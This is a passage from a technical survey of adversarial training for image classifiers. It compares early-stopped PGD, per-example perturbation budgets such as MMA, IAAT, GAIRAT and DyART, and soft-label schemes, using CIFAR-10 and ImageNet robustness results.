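where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The gap is −1 when the model is certain of the correct class, 0 at the boundary and 1 when it is certain of a wrong class. PGD stops as soon as the gap exceeds a threshold λ, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. In one schedule the rise takes place between epochs 30 and 70 of 100, so the last 30 epochs are ordinary adversarial training.

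With two classes, the threshold is equivalent to capping the loss at $-\log((1-\lambda)/2)$. The cap is 0.69 at λ = 0 and 1.39 at λ = 0.5, and it disappears at λ = 1. Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping PGD at the threshold solves the capped problem in this case. With more classes, stopping there is a rule of thumb, because the probability of the correct class no longer determines the gap.

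For a small CIFAR-10 network, they compared P-SAT with ordinary adversarial training, using AutoAttack at the budget of training:

| Budget | Clean, ordinary | Clean, P-SAT | Robust, ordinary | Robust, P-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 80.67% | 83.99% | 45.19% | 44.54% |
| 16/255 | 63.66% | 66.99% | 23.78% | 22.42% |
| 24/255 | 41.68% | 52.58% | 15.21% | 12.24% |

P-SAT gained clean accuracy and lost some robustness at every budget. On a Wide ResNet at 8/255, it improved both by only about a point.

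The gains were much larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With perturbations of 16/255, clean accuracy rose from 49.10% to 72.20% and robust accuracy from 28.00% to 31.25%. Sitawarin and colleagues judge perturbations of this size to be imperceptible on these images, which are 224 pixels wide. If they are right, the perturbed images were still correctly labelled, and the gain came from making the optimisation easier.

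They designed P-SAT for that purpose. They argue that a weaker attack early in training guides the network towards smoother regions of the loss surface, and they measured lower curvature in the P-SAT networks late in training. Results on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.45 also fit this explanation. Ordinary adversarial training produced a network that gave the same output for every image and had 11.22% accuracy. P-SAT reached 97.87% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, even though its attack had returned to full strength for the last ten epochs.

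### The comparison under AutoAttack

Addepalli and colleagues later trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 by all three methods. They tested them with AutoAttack, with a strong gradient-based attack named GAMA, and with Square Attack:

| Method | Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
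| FAT | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| ATES | 8/255 | 84.29% | 48.56% | 14.70% | 25.88% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| ATES | 16/255 | 66.78% | 47.52% | 26.50% | 32.55% |

At 8/255, early stopping raises clean accuracy by about three points and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a point, similar to the results for P-SAT. At 16/255, FAT's clean accuracy is ten points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy against GAMA is nearly four points lower. ATES is close to PGD training at 16/255, probably because its threshold rises until the attack is no longer restricted.

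FAT is 2.8 points less robust to Square Attack at 16/255, which Addepalli and colleagues use because its perturbations don't change the class a person sees. We would not expect this loss if FAT had removed only the training examples with wrong labels, so it seems to remove some useful examples as well.

FAT's advantage also varies with the perturbation budget. At 12/255, it reached 80.27% clean accuracy and 45.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, but plain PGD training at 8/255 did better on both.

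Two other papers show why the choice of evaluation attack matters in these comparisons. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that stopping the training attack early improves clean accuracy while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD stays comparable. *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) weakened the training attack on easily attacked images and found the same pattern under PGD, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell.

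### Images the model already misclassifies

If the model gets an unaltered image wrong, ordinary PGD has no boundary left to cross and pushes the image deeper into the wrong side. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, argue that such examples force a flexible network to bend its boundary around them. Their method, accuracy-aware adversarial training, changes the label that the attack uses. PGD raises the loss for the predicted class $\hat y$, while the training update still uses the inherited label $y$:

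$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ell(f(x+\delta),\hat y),\qquad \text{then train on } (x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

For a correctly classified image, $\hat y=y$, so the attack is the same as ordinary PGD. For a misclassified image, A3T moves the image away from the class the model wrongly predicts. Suppose a linear model predicts "positive" when $x_1+x_2>1$, so it misclassifies a positive point at (0.3, 0.4). With a budget of 0.1, ordinary PGD moves the point further from the boundary, to (0.2, 0.3), while A3T moves it closer, to (0.4, 0.5). FAT with τ = 0 leaves it where it is.

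Altinisik and colleagues prove that, for a linear two-class model, A3T never leaves a misclassified point further from the boundary than the ordinary attack does. With more than two classes, moving an image away from the predicted class may bring it closer to a third class instead of the correct one.

On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, A3T had 88.98% clean accuracy, against 87.30% for ordinary adversarial training. Its best robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.59%, against 52.68%. The gap was wider under AutoAttack, 52.07% against 44.04%, but the 44.04% figure comes from a public leaderboard, so differences in training set-up may explain much of the gap. A3T's robust accuracy still fell by about two points late in training. Altinisik and colleagues conclude that misclassified images are not the main cause of robust overfitting.

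The two-point example shows that A3T can fail when the budget is too large. If the weight is negative, the model predicts "negative" for the positive point at 1. With a budget of 1.5, A3T moves that point to −0.5, where the model predicts "positive". The inherited label now matches the model's prediction but is wrong, and training on it makes the weight more negative, so clean accuracy stays at 0%. Ordinary PGD would have moved the point to 2.5, and training on it there would have corrected the model.

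### What the stopping rule can't detect

FAT and ATES decide when to stop from the model's own output, so they limit how far a perturbation goes past the model's boundary. They have no information about the true boundary. In the earlier example of a grey patch, the brightness is 0.40, the label is "dark", and the true boundary is at 0.50. With a budget of 0.15, steps of 0.02 and τ = 0, the outcome depends on where the model switches to "light":

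| Model switches at | Ordinary attack ends at | Early-stopped attack ends at | Inherited label after early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.46 | right |
| 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | wrong, but only just |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | wrong |

Early stopping prevents the wrong label when the attack reaches the model's boundary well before the true one. If the model's prediction changes too late, the attack crosses the true boundary without triggering the stopping rule and then uses the rest of the budget. Training can also move a model down the table, because each update on a patch at 0.46 labelled "dark" pushes the model's boundary upwards, and only the light patches in the training set push it back.

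The protection therefore weakens as training succeeds. Zhang and colleagues found that FAT needed more gradient computations per image as training went on, with a jump each time the learning rate fell, because the network was getting harder to fool. As the attacks get longer, they become more like ordinary PGD, at the stage when perturbations are most likely to change what an image shows. ATES removes the restriction at that stage by design.

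For a very robust network, the rule may have no effect on most images. AutoAttack at 8/255 failed to fool Bartoldson and colleagues' network on about 74% of test images. On images like these, early-stopped PGD runs for all its steps, however the perturbed image looks to a person.

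## Setting a separate perturbation budget for each training example

Early stopping still gives every image the same perturbation budget, while another group of methods sets a separate budget for each training image. Most of these methods estimate the image's margin, or its distance from the model's decision boundary, and allow larger perturbations when the margin is larger. If the images near the model's boundary are also the ones whose true class is easiest to change, more perturbed images should still match the labels they inherit.

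### Max-margin training

Ding and colleagues, whose theorem says that training may shrink a margin when the budget exceeds it, set each image's budget equal to its current margin. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), has this objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

$S^+$ is the set of images that the model classifies correctly, and $d_\theta$ is an image's margin. Training widens the margin of each image in $S^+$ until it reaches the cap $d_{\max}$, after which the image no longer contributes to the objective. The misclassified images, $S^-$, have no margin to widen, so training minimises an ordinary classification loss $J$ on the unaltered images, with weight $\beta$.

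The margin is found by a search, so it isn't obvious how to compute its gradient. Ding and colleagues show that training can increase the margin without this gradient, by lowering the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, $\delta^*$, which reaches the nearest point of the boundary. Their score-difference loss is zero at $\delta^*$ and negative at every shorter perturbation. An update that makes it negative at $\delta^*$ too pushes the boundary further out, so the margin grows. This requires a suitably small update and a single nearest boundary point, because a second one at the same distance could stay where it was.

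In the earlier example with a margin of 3, one update changed the loss at distance δ from $\delta-3$ to $0.4\delta-0.8$, which shrank the margin to 2. At distance 3, where MMA trains, the same update raises the loss from 0 to 0.4, so MMA training would not favor it.

In practice the score difference gives unstable gradients, because the highest wrong class can switch abruptly. Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores:

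$$L(x,y)=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j(x)}-f_y(x)$$

The smooth version is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of 50%. With more than two classes, the model may still predict the correct class there, so the smooth version puts the boundary slightly too close and never too far away. Its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of cross-entropy, which the final algorithm uses to update the weights.

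### Finding the margin by bisection

For each correctly classified image, MMA estimates $\delta^*$ as follows:

1. Run PGD with a starting budget, which is the margin that the last search found for this image.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and vary only its length.
3. If the perturbation fooled the model, search between zero and its length. Otherwise search between its length and a fixed maximum.
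4. Halve the search interval repeatedly to find where the loss crosses zero.
5. If that length is below $d_{\max}$, train on the image perturbed by that much, with its inherited label.

Suppose the starting budget is 8 and the loss along PGD's direction is $\delta-3.3$, with distances in steps of 1/255:

| Interval | Midpoint | Loss at the midpoint | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 4 | 0.7 | 0 to 4 |
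| 0 to 4 | 2 | −1.3 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | −0.3 | 3 to 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 3.25 | −0.05 | 3.25 to 3.5 |

Halving the search interval five times locates the decision boundary to within 0.25, and the model trains on a perturbation of about 3.3 instead of 8. But the search covers only the direction that PGD found for a budget of 8. It misses any nearer crossing in another direction, so it tends to overestimate the margin.

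Bisection takes much less computation than moving toward the decision boundary in equal steps. In *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*, Nie, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared the two on the MNIST test set. They counted a hit when the model still classified the perturbed image correctly, but with a probability within 0.1 of that of the next most likely class. Equal steps (up to 30 of 0.01) had a hit rate of 20% and took about 271,000 calculations, while bisection (up to ten halvings) reached 85% with about 59,000. Their own search, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the step sizes, reached 97% with about 35,000.

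Training on boundary points alone made the loss surface around each image so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary. Ding and colleagues therefore mix in the unaltered images, giving them one third of the weight and the boundary points two thirds.

In the example with two training points at +1 and −1, this is enough to stop the oscillation. For any positive weight $w$ the boundary is at 0, so MMA moves both points there, where their original labels are ambiguous rather than clearly wrong. The score at 0 is zero for any $w$, so training on the moved points doesn't change $w$, while training on the unaltered points increases it. If $w$ is negative, the model misclassifies both points and MMA trains on them unaltered, which also increases $w$. Clean accuracy reaches 100% and stays there, even with a cap of 1.5, the budget at which ordinary adversarial training kept failing.

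### What max-margin training gains

On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues tested each network with many PGD attacks, including attacks built against other networks. The number after MMA is its cap in steps of 1/255:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
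| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA-20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage is that its cap needs little tuning. PGD training collapsed at 24/255, while MMA with a cap of 32/255 lost less than a point of clean accuracy compared with PGD training at 8/255 and was more robust to large attacks. MMA tolerates the higher cap because an image whose margin stays well below 32/255 never receives a perturbation of that size.

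TRADES is a stronger competitor to MMA-32. It has about the same clean accuracy and is more robust at every budget up to 12/255, by almost six points at 8/255. MMA-32 is more robust only from 16/255 upwards, and by less than two points.

In the $\ell_2$ experiment, PGD training left 37.8% of the training images with margins below 0.05, while MMA with a cap of 3.0 left 20.4%. The MMA paper concludes that PGD training fails to increase the margins of hard images and that MMA doesn't have this problem, although a fifth of the images still ended up almost on the boundary under MMA.

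### Raising and lowering each budget by trial

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, started from the problem of wrong labels. They argue that a budget of 8/255 is infeasible on CIFAR-10 because the allowed regions around images of different classes overlap. The regions around the training images don't overlap, since the closest pair from different classes is 54/255 apart. This measurement doesn't affect their other argument, which concerns pictures outside the dataset. They show a training image of a bird whose allowed region contains pictures that look like deer, and a model robust in the whole region would have to classify those pictures as birds.

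Their method, which they abbreviate to IAAT, remembers a budget for each image and adjusts it once per epoch. It runs PGD with the old budget plus a step γ. If the model withstands that attack, the larger budget becomes the target. If not, it tries the old budget, and if that fails too, the target is the old budget minus γ. The new budget is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the target. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255, so an image with a budget of 8/255 has three possible outcomes:

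| PGD at 9.9/255 | PGD at 8/255 | New budget |
|---|---|---|
| fails to fool the model | – | 8.19/255 |
| fools the model | fails to fool the model | 8/255 |
| fools the model | fools the model | 7.81/255 |

The model then trains on the image perturbed within the new budget, or on the unaltered image if it misclassifies the unaltered one. The average budget on CIFAR-10 settled at about 11/255, more than the usual 8/255, with some images far above that and others below it.

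An untrained network fails every test, so all the budgets would shrink at once. Balaji and colleagues avoid this with a warm-up of five or ten epochs with the budget fixed at 8/255. Without the warm-up, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 2.4 points higher clean accuracy but 3.1 points lower robust accuracy.

They tested with 1,000-step PGD, and on ImageNet the attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, which makes them easier to withstand:

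| Dataset and attack budget | Clean, fixed budget | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed budget | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

IAAT raises clean accuracy by four to twelve points, but it lowers robust accuracy by one to three points on the CIFAR datasets and by 13 points at the largest ImageNet budget. A smaller fixed budget would also raise clean accuracy and lower robustness. On CIFAR, Balaji and colleagues compared IAAT with networks trained at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and IAAT achieved a better tradeoff than any of them. On ImageNet they tested only one fixed budget, 16/255, so the gain there may come more from lowering the budgets than from adapting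 them to each example.

A larger CIFAR-10 network gained about four points of clean accuracy and nearly two points of robust accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy against perturbations made on a separately trained copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%.

### Three grades of budget

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) propose a coarser scheme in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*. They use DeepFool to measure how far each image lies from the decision boundary of a network already trained with a budget of 8/255. Misclassified images get no perturbation. Among correctly classified images, the 40% closest to the boundary get a budget of 5/255, the next 30% get 10/255 and the rest get 15/255. To save computation, they then replace the measured distance with the network's highest output score, which tends to rise with distance.

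The method also trains the new network to match, on unaltered images, the scores of a teacher adversarially trained at 6/255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.50% with ordinary adversarial training to 85.32%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.67% to 48.49%. On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by one point and robust accuracy by two, though TRADES remained more robust, at 53.44% against 52.13%. Some of these gains come from the teacher and a modified loss, so the graded budgets alone probably contribute less.

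In one check, raising the lowest budget from 3/255 to 7/255 changed robust accuracy under PGD only from 55.16% to 55.69%, so the budget for images near the boundary seemed to matter little for robustness.

### Following the boundary as it moves

Ding and colleagues compared margins at different epochs. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, measured how a single update moves the boundary. Let $\phi$ be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, and $\hat x$ the nearest boundary point to an image. The margin $R$ then changes at the rate

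$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{1}{\lVert\nabla_x\phi(\hat x)\rVert_q}\;\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The right-hand factors give the speed at which the update raises $\phi$ at the boundary point. Dividing by the slope of $\phi$ with respect to the input converts that into a distance. (For an $\ell_\infty$ margin, $q=1$, so the slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.)

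They applied this to one step of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255 in the batch used for the update, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% when the network had previously had only non-adversarial training, and to 29.4% when it was already partly robust. An update that helps most of a batch can therefore hurt a substantial part of it, which is consistent with the theorem by Ding and colleagues.

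Their own method, DyART, uses the formula to widen margins directly. It finds the nearest point of a smoothed boundary with 20 steps of a modified FAB attack, and minimises a cost that falls as the margin grows:

$$h(R)=\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha R}\ \text{ for } R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The penalty is steepest at small margins, so training prioritises increasing those. This preference is mild with the CIFAR-10 settings, $\alpha=3$ and $r_0=16/255$, where the slope at a margin of zero is only about 1.2 times the slope at the cut-off. A second loss term trains the network on unaltered images. In the network that had only had ordinary training, DyART reduced the share of images with margins below 4/255 that the boundary approached, from 29.2% to 15.3%.

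### The dispute over images near the boundary

MMA, IAAT and moderate-margin training perturb an image less when it is close to the model's decision boundary. Two other methods keep the full perturbation for such images and give them more weight in the loss.

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that because networks have limited capacity, training should give more weight to images that are easy to attack, since those determine where the boundary goes. Networks that easily fit every unaltered training image still failed to fit all the perturbed ones in 100 epochs. Zhang and colleagues argue that without the extra weight, the growing number of images that are already safe will dominate training, which they link to robust overfitting.

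Their method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by the number of PGD steps κ, out of $K$, before the model misclassifies it. One of their weight functions is

$$w=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With λ = 0 and a ten-step attack, an image misclassified after three steps has a weight of 0.98, and one misclassified after seven has a weight of 0.02. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. Like IAAT, it needs an initial period without adjustment, because the distances are not very informative while the classifier is poor.

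If wrong labels are a serious problem, GAIRAT should make that problem worse. A truly ambiguous image tends to be easy to attack, so it gets both the full perturbation and a high weight. Misclassified images, which MMA and IAAT leave unperturbed, get the highest weight.

GAIRAT's initial advantage over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a modified attack. Under 20-step PGD, its robust accuracy was 53.76%, against 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This scaling doesn't change any prediction, but it lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy to 43.89%, or 43.27% with more steps and restarts. Scaling weakened attacks on the network from ordinary adversarial training, whose lowest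 robust accuracy was 46.08%.

Scaling the scores concentrates the wrong classes' probability on the highest-scoring one, so the attack pushes toward that class instead of many at once. The three-class example from Robey and colleagues shows why this matters. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's first results to gradient masking that is hard to notice, since even 200 small PGD steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

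*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) kept the extra weight but measured distance differently. Its method, MAIL, uses gaps between the model's output probabilities, which vary continuously and don't depend on the path that PGD takes. Xu and colleagues object that a larger gap between outputs doesn't always mean a larger distance in input space.

They also trained most of these methods on the same Wide ResNet and tested them on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

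| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 69.11% | 50.14% | 16.98% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

GAIRAT is 15 points less robust than ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and adding MAIL to TRADES lowers robustness by four points. Giving extra weight to images near the boundary therefore reduced robustness here. But MMA also loses nine points, although it matched PGD training in its first tests. Some of that loss may come from the flat loss surface that Ding and colleagues noticed, which could have made PGD too weak for both training and testing.

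DyART is the only one of the four margin-based methods that beats ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, by 1.5 points. It partly fits both sides of the dispute. Like MMA, it trains at the nearest boundary point, so an image near the boundary gets a small perturbation, but it also gives slightly more weight to images with small margins.

### Cutting the budget for boundary images to a tenth

Wang, Ye and colleagues tested how much the budget for boundary images matters in *Robust Alignment* (April 2026). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255, leaving misclassified images unperturbed. They defined a boundary image as one that the model classifies correctly but that an attack within 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, can cause it to misclassify. For those images only, they cut the training perturbation to 0.8/255 in one run and to zero in another.

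Robust accuracy hardly changed in either case, and reducing the perturbation by a suitable amount raised clean accuracy. Making the same reductions for all the other correctly classified images instead sharply lowered robust accuracy.

The result agrees with the small effect that Liang and colleagues found when they varied their lowest grade of budget. It also suggests that full perturbations of boundary images reduce clean accuracy and barely improve robustness. Wang and colleagues add that changing the weights of these images matters little too, but the experiment didn't vary the weights, and GAIRAT's results suggest that large changes in weight can do considerable harm.

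They attribute the finding to a mismatch between what an image shows and how the network represents it. They argue that full perturbations of boundary images contain no pattern the network can learn, so they only make the boundary more complicated. Wrong labels would produce the same result, because removing them should improve clean accuracy without reducing real robustness. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because an image within 0.8/255 of the model's boundary may still be far from the true one.

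The method that they built on this, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), keeps boundary images at a tenth of the budget and adds a second loss term. For that term it crops or flips an image in two different ways to get $x_1$ and $x_2$, attacks both to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$, and asks the network to satisfy

$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

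So the prediction for a blend of the two attacked versions should match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked ones. Results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255 were:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
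| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

RAAT improves on ordinary adversarial training by 0.6 to 2 points in all four columns of the table. Cons-AT, an earlier method that makes predictions agree across two attacked versions of an image but doesn't adjust budgets, achieves most of that gain. RAAT's lead over it is at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues report that the reduced budget and the blending term each help on their own, but these results make a large effect from the budget unlikely.

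RAAT combined with ReBAT, a stronger recent method, reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using a similar network. ReBAT alone reached 82.09% and 50.72%.

### When the margin is a poor guide to the true boundary

All of these methods use the model to measure each image's distance from the decision boundary, or margin. A margin can be small because the image is ambiguous or because the model hasn't learned to recognise it. IAAT and GAIRAT use warm-up periods because nearly all small margins at the start of training are due to the model not having learned yet.

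The problem continues after the warm-up. Lee and Chung found far fewer persistently misclassified training images for a large network than for their ResNet-18 networks. Many of the images that the smaller networks misclassified must therefore have been hard for those networks but not hopelessly ambiguous. A method that sets budgets by the margin would give such images small budgets and might never teach the network to handle them, even though their labels would have stayed correct under larger perturbations.

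Balaji and colleagues offer some evidence that margins reflect ambiguity. Many of the images that IAAT gave small budgets look ambiguous and turn into another class at a perturbation of 16/255, while images with large budgets keep their class. But these are selected images, so they don't show how often the budget matched what people saw.

The opposite error produces wrong labels. MMA with a generous cap would train on the earlier grey patch (brightness 0.40, label "dark", true boundary at 0.50) as follows:

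| Model switches to "light" at | Budget MMA chooses | Perturbed brightness | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.42 | right, and a larger budget would be safe |
| 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.48 | right |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | wrong |

In the last row, a fixed budget of 0.15 would have stopped the attack at 0.55, which is also wrong but by less. MMA continues to 0.60 because the model's prediction changes too late, and training at 0.60 with the label "dark" pushes the model's boundary even further. IAAT has the same feedback loop, because it counts the attack as a failure and raises the budget as long as the model classifies the altered patch as "dark". Customized adversarial training also adapts each image's budget, but tries to limit the damage by changing the label as the perturbation grows.

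## Changing the label to fit the perturbed input

The alternative to changing the perturbation, as early stopping and individual budgets do, is to change the label. Suppose an attack alters a photograph of a frog until 60% of people would call it a frog and 40% a deer. A model trained on that image should learn those proportions, but the label inherited from the original photograph is 100% frog. A soft label can assign probability to both classes. Nobody has asked people about the perturbed images in a training set, though, so every method has to guess the proportions.

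### Label smoothing

The simplest guess treats all the wrong classes alike. Label smoothing takes a fixed share $s$ of the probability away from the labelled class and divides it equally among the other $K-1$ classes. (Some papers divide it among all $K$ classes, which changes the numbers slightly.)

With a soft label, cross-entropy is $-\sum_k y_k\log p_k$, and it is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target. A hard label always rewards the model for raising the score of the labelled class further. A smoothed label sets a limit, because the best gap between that score and each of the others is the logarithm of the ratio between their targets. With ten classes:

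| Share moved | Labelled class | Each other class | Ratio | Best gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | – | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.1% | 81 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% | 9 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |

Smoothing can get the confidence right, but it doesn't account for which other class the image has come to resemble. In the frog example, the hard label is 0.40 from the true distribution in total variation distance, the measure used in the proof that inherited labels are noisy. The best smoothed label, with $s=0.4$, is still 0.36 away because it gives "deer" only 4.4% and the other eight classes a total of almost 36%.

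It also doesn't stop the oscillation in the example with two training points at +1 and −1. With a budget of 1.5, the attack still moves the positive point to −0.5, now with the label "90% positive". Near a weight of zero, the new label makes every update about a fifth smaller but doesn't change its direction.

### Smoothing as an attack on the label

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, reached soft labels from another direction, by letting the attacker change the label as well as the image. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to $y_k$ is $v_k=-\log p_k$, so the attacker raises the loss most by moving probability to the classes that the model considers least likely. Their label for each wrong class is

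$$y'_k=\frac{s}{K-1}\cdot\frac{v_k-v_{\min}+\gamma}{\bar v-v_{\min}+\gamma}$$

Here $v_{\min}$ belongs to the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, $\bar v$ is the average over the wrong classes, and $\gamma$ is a small number such as 0.01. If all the wrong classes have equal predicted probability, the second fraction equals 1 and the formula gives ordinary label smoothing. Wang and Zhang therefore describe smoothing as an adversarial perturbation of the label.

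They limit $s$ so that the labelled class remains at least $\beta$ times as probable as any other. With ten classes and $\beta=9$, the limit is between 10% and 50%, depending on the model's predictions.

This label can be a worse description of the image than a smoothed one. Suppose the model gives the attacked frog 70% "frog", 26% "deer" and 0.5% for each other class. With $s=0.4$, the formula gives "deer" about 0.01% and each of the other eight classes 5%. The resulting label's distance from the true distribution is 0.40, the same as the hard label's, because the attacker avoids the class that the image resembles.

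Wang and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 networks with a one-step attack toward the most likely wrong class. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy was 43.4% with hard labels, 53.3% with smoothed labels and 55.3% with adversarial labels. More accurate labelling can't easily explain why adversarial labels did best.

The method was designed to shrink the loss gradient so that gradient-based attacks would fail, which risks gradient masking. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests with AutoAttack, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of about 29%, half of what its designers had reported.

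### Softer labels for larger perturbations

A fixed amount of smoothing treats a barely altered image and a heavily altered one alike. Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, tie the label to the budget. They observe that a good two-class model should predict 50% for each class at the boundary, however certain the original image was. Customized adversarial training, their method, gives image $i$ its own budget $\epsilon_i$ and the label

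$$\tilde y_i=(1-c\,\epsilon_i)\,y_i+c\,\epsilon_i\,u$$

where $u$ is a random distribution over the classes, drawn so that every way of dividing the probability is equally likely. Budgets start at zero. The algorithm attacks with the current budget plus 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and keeps the increase if the attack fails, up to a maximum of 8/255. With $c=10$, that maximum moves 31% of the label's probability into the random part.

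Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, extend the perturbation beyond the budget and soften the label along the way. If PGD finds the perturbation $\delta$, the "adversarial vertex" is $x_{av}=x+\gamma\delta$, with $\gamma=2$ on CIFAR-10. Training uses a random point between the image and the vertex, with a label mixed in the same proportion:

$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{av},\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2)$$

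The function $\phi(y,\lambda)$ gives the labelled class a probability of $\lambda$ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=0.1$, so the label is hard at the original image and uniform over the ten classes at the vertex.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) let the label become uniform at the edge of the budget itself:

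$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,y+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

With their setting of $\rho=10$, the original label loses its influence very quickly. These are the probabilities that the three formulas give the labelled class on CIFAR-10, assuming that customized training uses an image's whole budget and that PGD uses all of its 8/255:

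| Size of the perturbation | Customized training (average) | Vertex mixup | Confidence-calibrated training, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 89% | 15% |
| 4/255 | 86% | 78% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 55% | 10% |
| 16/255 | – | 10% | – |

The three columns disagree so much partly because the methods have different goals. Stutz and colleagues train the model to have low confidence on perturbed images, so that a confidence threshold can reject them rather than have them classified. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images that the model classifies correctly. Half of each training batch is unaltered, which trains the model to be confident on unaltered images.

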